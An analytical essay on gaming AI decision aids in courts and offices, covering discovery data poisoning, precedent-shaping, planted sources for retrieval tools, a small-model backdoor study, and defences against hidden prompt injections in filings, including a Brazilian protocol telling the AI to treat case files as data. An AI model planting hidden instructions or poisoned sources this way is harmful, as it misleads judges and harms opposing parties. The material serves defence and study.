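A party can also game a decision aid by tampering with the data its model learns from or searches, which computer scientists call data poisoning. Unlike hidden text, which changes how a model reads one file, poisoned data also changes how it reads other people's files. Researchers call the poisoning clean-label when every planted example has the correct label, so checking the examples one by one reveals nothing wrong.

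Some data poisoning would be sabotage. But a lawyer who labels documents narrowly or an insurer that settles an awkward claim also shapes what a model learns or finds, and may be acting lawfully.

### Labels under one party's control

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other during discovery, and the side that holds the documents searches for them. When it has millions of emails, its lawyers often use technology-assisted review (TAR). They label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a model learns from the labels and then sorts or ranks the rest. TAR helps a party rather than the judge, so it is a decision aid only in a loose sense, but a judge can't weigh an email that the model never found. The side that trains the model also has an incentive to let it miss emails that would hurt its case.

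Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, looked for ways to sabotage this process, much as security researchers attack a system before criminals do. Their running example is a real dispute in which nobody used TAR. The chip company Qualcomm sued Broadcom over a patent, and Broadcom replied that Qualcomm had given up its rights by taking part in a standards group, the Joint Video Team. Qualcomm denied taking part. At trial, Broadcom showed that Qualcomm had not handed over 21 emails from the group's mailing list, and later searches found thousands more relevant documents.

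Suppose Qualcomm had trained a model to do the search, using examples its lawyers chose. If their examples of irrelevant documents included many emails from other mailing lists, the model could have learned that mailing-list emails are irrelevant and missed the 21 that mattered, even though every label was correct. Training one model on two document requests can have a similar effect. If one request covers 100,000 patent documents and the other covers the 21 emails, the emails make up about 0.02% of the relevant documents, so the model can do well overall while missing all of them.

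The lawyers also choose when to stop. Many systems work in rounds, and the lawyers stop when few new relevant documents turn up or when estimated recall, the share of relevant documents found, reaches an agreed level. That level is usually 70 to 80%, so 20 to 30% of the relevant documents are normally not found. Guha and colleagues ran a small simulation with two relevant documents among 1,329 irrelevant emails. They gave the model one of the two as a starting example, and it confidently misclassified the other until about the 400th round. A party that stopped at round 300 would have missed it. The simulation used a very simple model, and other systems may behave differently.

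A single quality figure can also hide poor results on part of a collection. Suppose there are 800 relevant reports and 200 relevant emails, and the model finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. Overall recall is 75%, which sounds adequate, but recall on the emails is only 25%, and people tend to be more candid in emails. Epic Games made a similar complaint in its lawsuit against Apple. It said that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatic email, and that by counting them Apple could report more than 75% recall while finding only 57% of the other relevant documents.

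These calculations assume that somebody knows which documents are relevant. Often the only people who can say are the lawyers for the party whose files are being searched. Suppose that 10,000 documents in a company's files are relevant, but its lawyers read the request narrowly and recognise only 5,000 of them. They train the model on that reading, and it finds 4,000. The same lawyers then check the result by labelling a random sample on the same narrow reading. They report a recall of 80% (4,000 out of 5,000), when true recall is 40% (4,000 out of 10,000). Separate figures for emails and reports wouldn't expose the problem, because the other 5,000 documents don't count as relevant in any category.

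Lawyers also check the elusion rate, the share of relevant documents among those the model rejected. If the company has 250,000 documents and everything the model picked is relevant, then it rejected 246,000, of which 6,000 are relevant. The true elusion rate is 2.4%, but the company's lawyers would recognise only 1,000 of the 6,000 and report 0.4%. Even the true rate sounds harmless, although the model missed 60% of the relevant documents. The rate is low because relevant documents are rare in most collections.

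Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse is possible but less of a danger than people expect. Courts can already punish deliberate manipulation, as they have punished parties who deleted emails or altered a photograph. Manipulation is also hard to complete. A model steered away from certain emails may still find a few of them, and the other side can question witnesses and propose its own search terms, which is how Broadcom caught Qualcomm. Systems that keep learning throughout the review probably depend less on the first examples. Technology-assisted review (TAR) also gives the other side something to check, whereas lawyers who searched by hand seldom measured what they had missed.

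They worry more about choices that a court would struggle to punish, such as using a poor text-recognition program, combining requests or stopping early, since each could be an honest attempt to save money. Companies that face many lawsuits also keep labelled documents from earlier cases, which they can use to find out which software does badly on short chat messages, for example, and choose it when the chat messages are damaging. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often any of this happens. The narrow reading in the example above could be made in good faith, because lawyers often disagree honestly about what is relevant.

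### When an LLM does the review

An LLM needs no labelled training set. Lawyers describe in writing what counts as relevant, and the model applies the description to each document. Instead of controlling the labels, the party controls these written instructions, or prompts, and the sample that people check afterwards. A narrow description can produce the same 40% as narrow labels. Three orders from the federal court for Northern California, all issued within about a week in the summer of 2026, gave the other side very different rights to examine this process.

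On 30 June, Judge Laurel Beeler ruled in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which subscribers accuse LinkedIn of monopolising its market. LinkedIn planned to run 25 search phrases over the files of 19 people and give the resulting 204,444 documents to Relativity aiR, an LLM review tool. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that LinkedIn told the subscribers that it had used no training set, that the tool was making the final decisions on relevance, and that people would check samples from each category. The subscribers wanted the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human checkers. They also wanted the judge to forbid the filtering by search phrase.

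She refused both requests. The parties' existing agreement required them only to disclose that they were using TAR, and a party that wants to inspect the other side's search must first point to a specific gap in what it received. The subscribers had pointed only to the number of documents. They had also never argued that the search phrases used for filtering were too narrow, and without the filtering LinkedIn would have had to process several terabytes of data.

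The ruling follows settled law but leaves the subscribers in an awkward position. As ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out, only the party that holds the documents has the data needed to measure elusion. The other side has to find a gap in the production before it can see those figures. Filtering the documents first can also make the figures look better. If the search phrases catch 60% of the relevant documents and the tool finds 80% of those, true recall is 48%, but a check on the filtered documents alone would show 80%.

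Two days later, another judge in the same district allowed more in the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) case against Uber. This review used ordinary TAR, and the FTC objected to the scope of what it was receiving. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, report that the court ordered a random sample of the training documents that reviewers had tagged as irrelevant. Such a sample would expose the narrow reading in the example above. The lawyers in that example wrongly reject about 2% of all documents, so if they had drawn their training set at random, a sample of 500 rejected documents would contain about ten that the other side could recognise as relevant.

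The third order, in *James v. Cerebras* on 7 July, approved terms the parties had negotiated. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists them. Each side must disclose every prompt, and any later change to it within three business days. Each side must also test a random sample of the documents the AI excluded, at 95% confidence with a margin of plus or minus 2 points, and the parties expect the elusion rate to be at most 3%. *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate*, on the blog of ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, notes that these are nearly the same disclosures that the subscribers failed to get from LinkedIn.

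The 3% ceiling is weaker than it looks, because the company that missed 60% of the evidence had a true elusion rate of 2.4% and would pass even an honest test. The usual formula gives a sample of about 2,400 documents. About 59 of them would be relevant, and the company's own lawyers would recognise about ten. The duty to disclose prompts is probably more useful, because the other side can read the narrow definition and object before the review is over. eDiscovery Today expressed surprise that the parties agreed to disclose prompts, since lawyers could claim that they are confidential work product. Berman and colleagues advise their readers to make that claim.

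Courts began to deal with these questions in 2025. In March, in a copyright case against Stability AI, a judge found it appropriate for the parties' agreement to "meaningfully address validation procedures", as quoted in EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific*. In June, in litigation brought by passengers over sexual assaults, a court let Uber review samples of some plaintiffs' social media activity, see which items their lawyers had labeled relevant, and dispute the rest, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*. Individuals can label narrowly too, but checking their labels exposes far more private information than checking a company's.

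As the law firms and trade sites describe them, none of these orders rests on a finding that anyone rigged a review. The parties were arguing about whether they could find out if someone had.

### Correct rulings chosen for their effect

Precedent works a little like training data, because lower courts have to work out a general rule from the cases that a higher court has decided. Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, turn this comparison into a model. A high court decides each case by its own rule. Lower courts can't see that rule, so they apply a method A to the high court's past rulings and get a learned rule f. A litigator wants lower courts to follow a different rule, g, and chooses which real cases to take to the high court. The aim is to make this as small as possible:

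share of future cases x in which f(x) ≠ g(x), where f = A(past rulings + new rulings)

The litigator can't influence how the high court decides a case. It only chooses which cases the court gets to decide.

Suppose Ana Prado's insurer refuses to pay for flood damage to her bar, and a number from 0 to 1 measures how strong such a claim is. The high court has ruled on two claims, rejecting one at 0.2 and upholding one at 0.8. Lower courts follow whichever ruling is nearer, so claims above 0.50 win there. The high court would accept any claim above 0.45, but nobody has brought it one between 0.2 and 0.8.

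A policyholders' group finds a claim at 0.46, takes it to the high court and wins. The nearest rulings on either side are now at 0.2 and 0.46, so the learned line drops to the midpoint, 0.33. Prado's claim, at 0.40, now succeeds in the lower courts, although the high court would have rejected it. Then an insurer loses a claim at 0.44 in a lower court, appeals and wins. The line moves to 0.45, the midpoint of 0.44 and 0.46.

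| High court rulings on record | Line that lower courts follow | Claims they decide wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 lost, 0.8 won | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.50 lose |
| The same, and 0.46 won | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.45 win |
| The same, and 0.44 lost | 0.45 | None |

The high court decided all four claims correctly, so the policyholders' move resembles clean-label poisoning, as Dutz and colleagues note. The gap in the record gave the group its influence. If the high court had already rejected a claim at 0.40, the win at 0.46 would have moved the line only to 0.43.

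The correction depends on somebody appealing. Insurers have a strong reason to appeal when they lose a claim they should have won. But when a licensing office approves a doubtful application from a chain of bars and no neighbour objects, nobody appeals. The approval is added to the office's collection of past decisions, and the boundary between approval and refusal stays where the chain moved it.

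### Why a losing case can pay

A litigator can also gain from a case it is sure to lose. In the most extreme example that Dutz and colleagues give, put here in insurance terms, lower courts start out accepting every claim. An insurers' association wants them to accept a special 5% of claims and reject the rest. The high court would reject that 5% and accept the rest. The association backs a claim from the special group and loses. The lower courts now have only that rejection to follow, so they reject every claim. The share of claims decided against the association's wishes falls from 95% to 5%.

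Something milder can happen with the numbers in the table. After the win at 0.46, the line stands at 0.33. Suppose the policyholders' group thinks this is too generous, because paying weak claims raises everyone's premiums, and would prefer 0.40. The only claim it can find is at 0.41. The group wants that claim to succeed, but the high court rejects it, and the line moves to 0.435, which is half as far from 0.40 as 0.33 was.

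The order and number of cases also matter. In this model, an early loss at 0.44 is permanent, and no later win can bring the line below about 0.445. In other examples, any one case alone hurts the litigator, but several together give it everything it wants. Choosing the best available case each time therefore doesn't work, and neither does choosing the best pair. Dutz and colleagues give a method that finds the best set from a list of real cases, in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the list's length. A group with a hundred candidate cases would need about ten thousand steps, which a computer can do easily.

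They also study cases with several features, where lower courts draw a straight boundary that leaves as much room as possible on either side. Only the rulings closest to the boundary determine its position. If the litigator can bring any case it likes, two cases are enough to produce any achievable boundary. A past ruling that contradicts the litigator's goal can make that goal unachievable, so a court with a dense record of rulings is harder to steer.

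The model makes strong assumptions: the litigator knows exactly how the high court will rule, nobody else brings cases, and the high court gives no reasons. Dutz and colleagues leave rival litigators to future work, so the insurer's reply in the table goes beyond their results. They also warn that we can't necessarily draw any conclusions about US courts from such a simple model. Real judges read the reasoning behind a ruling and can explain why a claim at 0.40 differs from one at 0.46.

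An AI aid may fit the model better than a judge does, because a search tool that returns the most similar past rulings comes close to following the nearest one. If an LLM drafts from those results, the official may see only rulings in cases that somebody chose to bring. This is my inference, and I know of no test of it on a working court tool.

It would also be odd to call all of this gaming, since lawyers have long chosen cases for their effect on the law. Dutz and colleagues give the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a school case that its lawyers designed to undermine racial segregation far beyond schools.

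### Claims that settle before a ruling

A party can shape the record by keeping cases out of it. In a 1974 essay, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the law professor Marc Galanter distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers, from "one-shotters", who go to court once. A repeat player cares about the rule a case sets as well as the money, so it can settle cases that might set a bad precedent for it and fight those that should set a good one.

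In the flood example, the insurer anticipates the claim at 0.46 and pays the claimant before the high court rules, so the line stays at 0.50. A ruling would have moved the line to 0.33. If 1,000 claims arise each year, spread evenly over the scale, the insurer would then have had to pay 170 more of them annually, so it can offer the claimant far more than one flooded kitchen is worth. The claimant has only one claim at stake and little reason to refuse, unless a campaign group is paying for the case and cares about the rule. Each year, 50 claims between 0.45 and 0.50 fail in the lower courts, although the high court would have accepted them.

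Something like this happened in the US Supreme Court in 2012. The city of St Paul had asked the court to limit a rule that lets people challenge housing policies for their discriminatory effects, and supporters of the rule feared they would lose. St Paul withdrew the case after the Justice Department agreed to stay out of two unrelated whistleblower suits against the city. In 2015 the court upheld the rule in another case by five votes to four, though nobody can know how it would have ruled in the first.

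Published judgments leave out the cases that settled, and those cases are not a random selection. If insurers settle the strong claims and fight the weak ones, claimants will lose more often in the published judgments than they would if every claim went to judgment. A model that learns from those judgments will underestimate Prado's chances, and she may then accept a low offer. Checking the training data won't reveal the problem, since every judgment in it is genuine and the settlements are usually confidential.

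### Sources that research tools search

Only a judge can add a ruling to the record, but many research tools also search material that anyone can publish. The tool finds the pages that best match the question and passes them to an LLM, which writes the answer. To influence the answer, someone has to get a text among those pages. The text can be fully visible and contain no instructions to the LLM.

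Several tests have shown that planted text can change the answers AI systems give. In *PoisonedRAG*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Wei Zou and colleagues planted five texts in a collection of millions and made an LLM give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question about 90% of the time. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him as a champion hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim.

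Attackers also need to plant fewer documents in training data than researchers had assumed. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents could plant a hidden trigger in a small LLM or one 20 times larger. The trigger only made the model write gibberish, which is very different from making it favour one side of a legal argument.

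These demonstrations took place under easy conditions. Zou and colleagues controlled the collection, and nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating reporters. A planted page has much more competition on a question that thousands of reliable pages already answer.

Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Russian websites about a third of the time. The network publishes millions of articles that few people read, so they may be intended mainly for software. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and found false claims in only about 5% of answers. The chatbots cited the network mostly on obscure questions that better sources had not covered. Planted sources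 would therefore probably be most effective on the narrow technical points common in contested proceedings, such as how a particular noise meter behaves outdoors.

Businesses have tried something similar for profit. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described 31 companies whose websites offered buttons for summarising a page with AI. The buttons also told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trustworthy source. Microsoft did not establish how often this changed later answers.

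No court appears to have caught a party planting a source to win a particular case. The nearest example is probably an accident in the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, where a trial judge signed an order that relied on nonexistent court decisions. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted it. The state's appeal court threw out the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500. If the wife had not appealed, the invented decisions would have remained in a genuine court order, where a search tool or another lawyer could find them.

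Planting sources is an old and accepted practice in patenting. An inventor can't patent something that an earlier publication already describes, so companies sometimes publish an idea just to stop rivals from patenting it. IBM ran a bulletin largely for this purpose for forty years. Such a publication is legitimate if it describes something that works. But an LLM can write thousands of plausible descriptions of things that nobody has built. An examiner's search tool compares wording, so the examiner has to judge whether the things described would work, and has little time to do it.

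Sometimes the sources lean one way even though nobody planted anything. ComplexDiscovery counted at least eight analyses of the LinkedIn order from law firms and discovery companies within a month. Several came from companies that sell document review, and most of the law firms mainly represent businesses. Their accounts of the order may be accurate, but much of the advice is for companies that want to keep their prompts and error rates private. If someone asks a research tool about the other side's right to see that information, the tool will find mostly that advice.

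## Checking documents and testing the aid

Courts cannot control what law firms publish, but they do control what happens to a filing between upload and decision. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) sets out many of the possible checks in its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), which it unanimously approved on 9 June 2026 as guidance for the courts it supervises. The guidance supports Proseg-IA, a national programme to protect court AI against manipulation. It recommends measures ranging from text extraction to audit logs but does not require them.

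### Comparing the page with the extracted text

The earliest check compares what a reader sees with what the software extracts. The CNJ recommends that extraction software keep each passage's size, colour, contrast, position and layer, and its source document and page. Fixed rules like those in the résumé study can then flag suspect passages. That study's slower method compares the extracted text with an image of the page, so it can also catch text hidden in ways the rules don't cover.

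Only the visible text then goes to the model. The software holds back the rest, including comments and unusual file metadata.

Checking for concealed text stops hidden facts as well as hidden commands. Barach argues that searching for suspicious wording will eventually fail because an attacker can always rephrase, whereas invisible text is odd in a résumé whatever its content. In Barach's test, the detector caught all 64 planted texts that were concealed in some way, but only 4 of the 8 in plain view.

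Invisible text can also be harmless. A scanned document often carries an invisible layer of recognised text so that people can search it. Dropping all invisible text would leave the model with nothing from such a scan, so the software has to check whether the layer matches the scanned image.

Barach's whole defence took under half a millisecond per document, although the documents averaged only 462 characters and the tool can't yet handle PDF or Word files. Rebuilding a court's systems is far more expensive than running such a defence. The CNJ would prefer a separate system that prepares documents before any generative tool processes them, but it accepts that courts can't do everything at once.

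It therefore sorts the measures into three levels. The initial level includes human supervision, logs and basic controls on the output. The middle level includes setting suspect text aside, and the top level includes tests with deliberately manipulated files. A court could complete the initial level and still lack the check that finds white text, but the CNJ asks courts to start with the most exposed systems, those that use generative AI on documents from outside.

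### Deleting hidden text or recording it

Once the software has found a suspect passage, the court can delete it or set it aside. In technical note 19/2026, CIJMG suggested that the Minas Gerais state court study filters to remove metadata, hidden text and suspicious formatting. Deletion protects the model, but if the filter keeps no copy, it also destroys the evidence, and neither the judge nor the other side learns of the attempt to manipulate the model.

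The CNJ advises against silently deleting the passage. The system should keep it out of the model's input, preserve it, record the technical reason and the page, and let a person review it. The court then adds a certificate to the case record, which might identify the document, describe what was unusual about it (such as invisible text or zero-width characters), state what the AI system did with the passage, and give the time and model version. This partly meets a request from the lawyers' institute IAB, which wanted standards for identifying and recording hidden commands while preserving each side's right to respond.

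Recording takes more work than deleting because somebody has to look at each passage. The amount of work depends mostly on how often the filter is wrong.

### How many flags are false alarms

Suppose a court receives 100,000 filings a year, and 1% of them contain hidden text. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
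| Hidden text | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| No hidden text | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,930 | 97,070 | 100,000 |

Two out of three flagged filings contain no hidden text, because clean filings outnumber the others by 99 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces many flags. The filter is still useful because a clerk who spends ten minutes on each filing could check the flagged ones in about 12 working weeks, while checking all 100,000 would take more than eight years.

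Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few cases. If the filter caught every hidden text but wrongly flagged 2% of clean filings, 34% of its flags would be right. If it still caught only 95% of hidden texts but wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean filings, 66% of its flags would be right.

Barach's detector raised no false alarms on 32 clean résumés, but a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate would do the same about half the time (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). Barach also generated the clean résumés, so they probably contained fewer oddities than real ones. Barach warns that the rate may not be zero elsewhere.

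Even a correct flag doesn't prove cheating, because the hidden text may come from a template or a leftover watermark, as with the résumés. If the filings resembled the résumés in Zhang and colleagues' study, only about 65 of the 950 correctly flagged would contain a command to an AI. The number could be higher, since lawyers have less reason than job applicants to hide keywords.

A court that fined everyone the filter flagged would therefore punish 1,980 filers whose documents hid nothing, and an unknown number who had never seen the hidden text in their own files. Barach expects such mistakes to affect some filers more than others, because unusual formatting depends on the software and templates people have. Barach recommends sending flagged documents to a person, with the evidence attached. CIJMG suggests that, before imposing a fine, the judge ask the party whether the filing contains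 a hidden prompt. This takes one extra order and gives someone with a bad template the chance to explain.

### Keeping the filing apart from the instructions

The next safeguard is for planted text that gets past the filter. The office puts the applicant's text in a marked block and states in its own instructions that the block contains material to assess, never orders to follow. It also removes any copy of the block's end marker from the applicant's text so that a party can't close the block early. This safeguard, which Barach calls channel separation, adds about 220 characters to each request.

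In Barach's test, 72 of the 104 documents contained planted text. Half of these used well-known phrasings, and half used new wording chosen to get past the filter. An attack counted as successful if the screener followed the planted text, scored the résumé more than 10 points out of 100 higher than the same résumé without the text, or moved the candidate up to the best verdict.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 72 |
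|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Redacting phrases that look like instructions | 44 |
| Removing parts of the file that a reader can't see | 24 |
| All filters together | 12 |
| Separation alone | 0 |
| Separation and all filters | 0 |

The 12 attacks that survived all the filters show how rewording defeats filtering. The zeros are much weaker evidence, because the rules of Barach's simulated screener made it obey orders outside the block and ignore orders inside it, so separation could hardly fail. Barach expects a real model to respect the block only partly. The tests of LLMs as graders suggest that the newest large models would respect it better than older ones. Developers can train a model to respect the boundary more reliably, but an office that rents access to someone else's model normally can't.

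Separation also does nothing about a false certificate or a slanted argument.

### The protocol taken up in Acre

Judges and clerks can try a cruder form of separation without changing any software. TRF5, a federal appeals court in north-eastern Brazil, wrote a security protocol called PSPIJ, a long instruction that the user pastes in at the start of each AI session. CIJAC, the intelligence centre of the Acre state court, adopted it in July 2026, together with the Minas Gerais note, in *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026).

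The protocol has 11 guidelines. The AI must follow instructions only from its user and treat everything in the case file as data. It must look for signs of an injection, such as commands, false claims of authority, requests to send data elsewhere and invisible characters. It warns the user about mild signs and withholds the draft after serious ones until the user confirms. Before delivering anything, it compares the draft with the task and rereads it as an outside auditor would. If the request conflicts with something in the file, it asks the user. Other guidelines ban invented precedents and protect sensitive data. Only a set phrase from the user can switch the protocol off, so a filing can't do it.

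The protocol is free and works with almost any tool from the first day. But it is text, like the filing, and works only if the model gives it priority over the filing's text. The same model writes the draft and audits it, so it may repeat its own mistake. Users also have to remember to paste in the protocol. CIJAC presents it as an aid that does not replace the user's own judgment.

Acre's two borrowed texts don't fit together well. PSPIJ stops and asks when it finds a serious sign of injection, but the sample instruction from Minas Gerais tells the AI to go on and draft a penalty. The Minas Gerais instruction also tells the AI to report whether it obeyed the hidden command, but if it did, somebody else was steering the model that writes the report.

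CIJMG also proposed a second AI to audit the first. This at least separates the auditor from the writer, but it raises computing costs, and an auditor that reads the same filing is exposed to the same planted text. Giving the auditor only the cleaned text and the summary would be safer.

### Checking claims against outside records

If Prado types the false noise certificate in ordinary letters, it passes every check described so far, so somebody has to ask the laboratory whether it issued the certificate.

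Outside records work well for catching invented documents and false figures that can be checked against an authority's own, such as the capacity the fire service approved for the room. They don't help with facts that nobody recorded, or with a true statement that leaves something out. For example, the laboratory would confirm that it measured the noise, but that wouldn't show that the doors were shut at the time.

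Checking certificates mostly takes staff time, though the office also needs legal permission to look at the records. The office can reduce the time by asking for the issuer's name and the certificate number on the form, so that each check takes a minute or two. If it still can't check everything, it can check a random sample. If 10 out of 200 sampled certificates are false, about 5% of the rest probably are too, and the office can decide whether to check them all.

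Record checks also produce false alarms. The laboratory may have filed a genuine certificate under the previous owner's name. A mismatch, like a hidden passage, should therefore lead to a question to the applicant.

### Running the case again

In a two-party proceeding, the office can test how stable the aid's recommendation is by running the case again with the parties' texts in the opposite order. If the recommendation changes, as many rulings did in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the official should disregard it and decide from the file.

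A single changed answer doesn't prove that order was the cause, because a model's answers also vary at random. The office could run each order five times to check. If the residents win all five runs when their text comes first and none when it comes second, the order is determining the outcome. If they win four out of five either way, the model is just slightly inconsistent.

Ten runs need ten times the computing, so it may make more sense for an office to run the test before buying an aid than in every case. The office could run 200 decided cases in both orders. If 22 answers changed, officials could review cases like those by hand. If 116 changed, the office should choose another model.

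Reversing the order can't reveal an argument that sways the model from either position, a hidden instruction that moves with its author's text, or a mistake the model makes every time. A one-party proceeding has no opponent to swap with. The office could shuffle Prado's annexes instead, but that would test only how the aid handles her own file.

When a court has found hidden text, it can run the file through the aid with and without the passage and compare the summaries. The CNJ recommends keeping what this test requires, including the suspect passage, the model version, the court's own instructions, the settings, and the input and output. If the summaries differ more than those from two runs of the same clean file normally do, the passage probably had an effect. The court can then look for earlier decisions that used a similar document.

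The CNJ also recommends a fixed format for the answer. A summary should contain only set fields, such as the main facts, the requests, the points in dispute and the uncertainties, preferably with a page reference for each. The references let a reviewer check whether a page supports what the summary says, but they don't help the reviewer find facts the summary leaves out. An office could cover part of that gap by using ordinary software to list the annexes the summary never cites, which in Prado's case would include the noise report.

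### Whether reviewers correct a misled summary

Brazilian courts rely heavily on the judge to catch what the software misses. Under the CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), AI may support a decision but may not make one without the judge's guidance, interpretation, verification and review, and the judge remains fully responsible for the result. Systems must require human supervision, let the judge change anything the AI produced, and let users review in detail the generated text and the data behind it. The resolution bans tools that prevent such review or leave users wholly dependent on the result.

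These articles don't specify how much of the file a judge must read. The CNJ's *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026) approved the June guidance. In that ruling, the rapporteur, Rodrigo Badaró, wrote that formally affirming that the decision remains human isn't enough, because judges and staff need the technical means to spot manipulation. The guidance warns that without sources, logs and marked passages, supervision may become a formality where caseloads are high. TJRO, the Rondônia state court, had already told judges and staff to watch for discrepancies between the case file and the AI's output, which they can do only if they know the file.

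The Brazilian documents make this argument but include no measurements. Some of the best experimental evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. These specialists could see the image itself, while an official who reads a summary and opens two of nine annexes has less information to check the aid against.

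The experiment with radiologists isn't an exact comparison. A wrong category is an error on a single point, while an official who opened the noise report could see at once that the summary had left it out. Nobody was trying to deceive the radiologists, either. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a reviewer's signature as proof that the reviewer would have caught a mistake. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and similarly found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require.

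Officials might resist a misleading summary better if they read the file first. Fogliato and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often. This was true whether the AI was right or wrong, so the arrangement leads people to reject some good advice as well as bad. Recording an opinion first didn't lengthen the task, but an X-ray takes far less time to read than Prado's ninety pages.

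The official has forty minutes for the whole file, so she can't read everything before she opens the summary. She could read the form and the two annexes that matter most for a late licence, write down a provisional view, and then check the summary for anything she missed. She would choose the annexes herself, so a manipulated summary couldn't steer her away from the noise report. She would still miss a problem that the summary left out if it was in an annex she hadn't read.

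### Logs that both sides can inspect

Ramos Neto and colleagues argue that detecting injections is not enough, because courts have had no national procedure for revealing the hidden text, preserving it, having an expert examine it and letting both sides comment. If a court misses an injection, the fairness of the case depends on how skilled the attacker was. They want defences built into the systems themselves and a national protocol that binds courts and lawyers.

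The June guidance answers part of the first complaint, because it covers preservation, controlled reprocessing and certification in the record, but it leaves the judge to work out how to hear the parties. The second complaint is harder to answer. The main tool for it is logs, which don't prevent anything at the time but let someone find out later what happened. The CNJ recommends that a log connect the input, the passages the model used and the answer, and record the model and prompt versions, the filters and alerts that were triggered, and the user who made the request.

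Under Resolution 615, a court's system must automatically record when generative AI helped write a judicial act, but the judge can choose whether to mention it in the decision. Electronic case systems must list the AI models in use and their versions, and the bar, prosecutors and public defenders have access to audit and monitoring reports. Lawyers can learn from these sources which tools a court has and how they perform in general, but a losing party can't learn what the tool did with its filing. Ramos Neto and colleagues point out that the parties usually don't know which system a court used, or at what stage.

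Suppose the residents upstairs objected to Prado's licence and lost. With the log for their case, they could see that the aid received their noise measurements but didn't use them in the summary, which would give them a specific omission to raise on appeal. Without the log, they could only guess from the wording of the decision. The log might not show why the measurements were left out, since a hidden instruction, a persuasive reply from Prado and an ordinary mistake can all cause the same omission. If a judge used a private subscription, which the resolution allows where the court offers no tool of its own, the court may have no detailed log.

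Opening logs also creates work for the office, which has to store them, remove confidential material and answer requests. Judges may object to revealing drafts they rejected. A log that includes the office's instructions to the model would reveal those instructions to the residents, but also to a chain of bars that files again next month.

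## Secrecy, disclosure and penalties

A chain of bars that reads the office's instructions in a log can write its next application to fit them, so the office may prefer to reveal nothing. Ana Prado has a reason to report a capacity of 99 instead of 130 only if she knows that the score jumps at 100. Officials in many fields make this argument for secrecy. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) cites, among other examples, US police forces that refused to explain their phone-tracking devices in case suspects learned to evade them.

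One objection to secrecy is that people are owed reasons. If the office refuses Prado without explaining why, neither she nor a court hearing her appeal can tell whether the aid misread her file.

Frequent filers also learn the rule despite the secrecy. Suppose the chain knows that the cut-off lies between 50 and 90 and can work out its own scores. The outcome of an application that scores 70 shows which half of that range contains the cut-off, and after five well-chosen applications the chain knows the cut-off to within little more than a point. Prado gets only one outcome, and it comes too late to help her.

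Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, describe the same imbalance in US highway policing. Guidelines for spotting drug couriers told officers to look for a single key on the key ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. Large trafficking groups, unlike innocent travellers, can work out such rules from their drivers' arrests. Once these groups adapt, a larger share of the searches falls on innocent drivers and petty criminals.

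### What a wrong guess costs

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, ask whether an office makes fewer mistakes when applicants have to guess its rule. They define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the office's rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess at it. The first term is the error rate when applicants tailor their files to the guess, and the second is the error rate when they know the rule. If the first is larger, the office would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

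In the licence example, where a point costs 0.05 and approval is worth 1, a published cut-off of 70 lets in exactly the deserving bars, those with true scores of 50 or more. If the office hides the cut-off and everyone guesses 65, applicants with true scores from 45 to 65 raise their scores only to 65, and those between 65 and 70 change nothing because they think they are safe. The office refuses them all, including every deserving applicant with a true score between 50 and 70. Cut-offs of 65 and 70 would give different results for only 5% of the original files, but hiding the rule raises the error rate by 20 percentage points, which is the price of opacity.

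If everyone guesses 75 instead, only the deserving applicants between 50 and 55 lose out, because they think the cut-off is beyond their reach. The rest get their licences, but many pay for points they didn't need.

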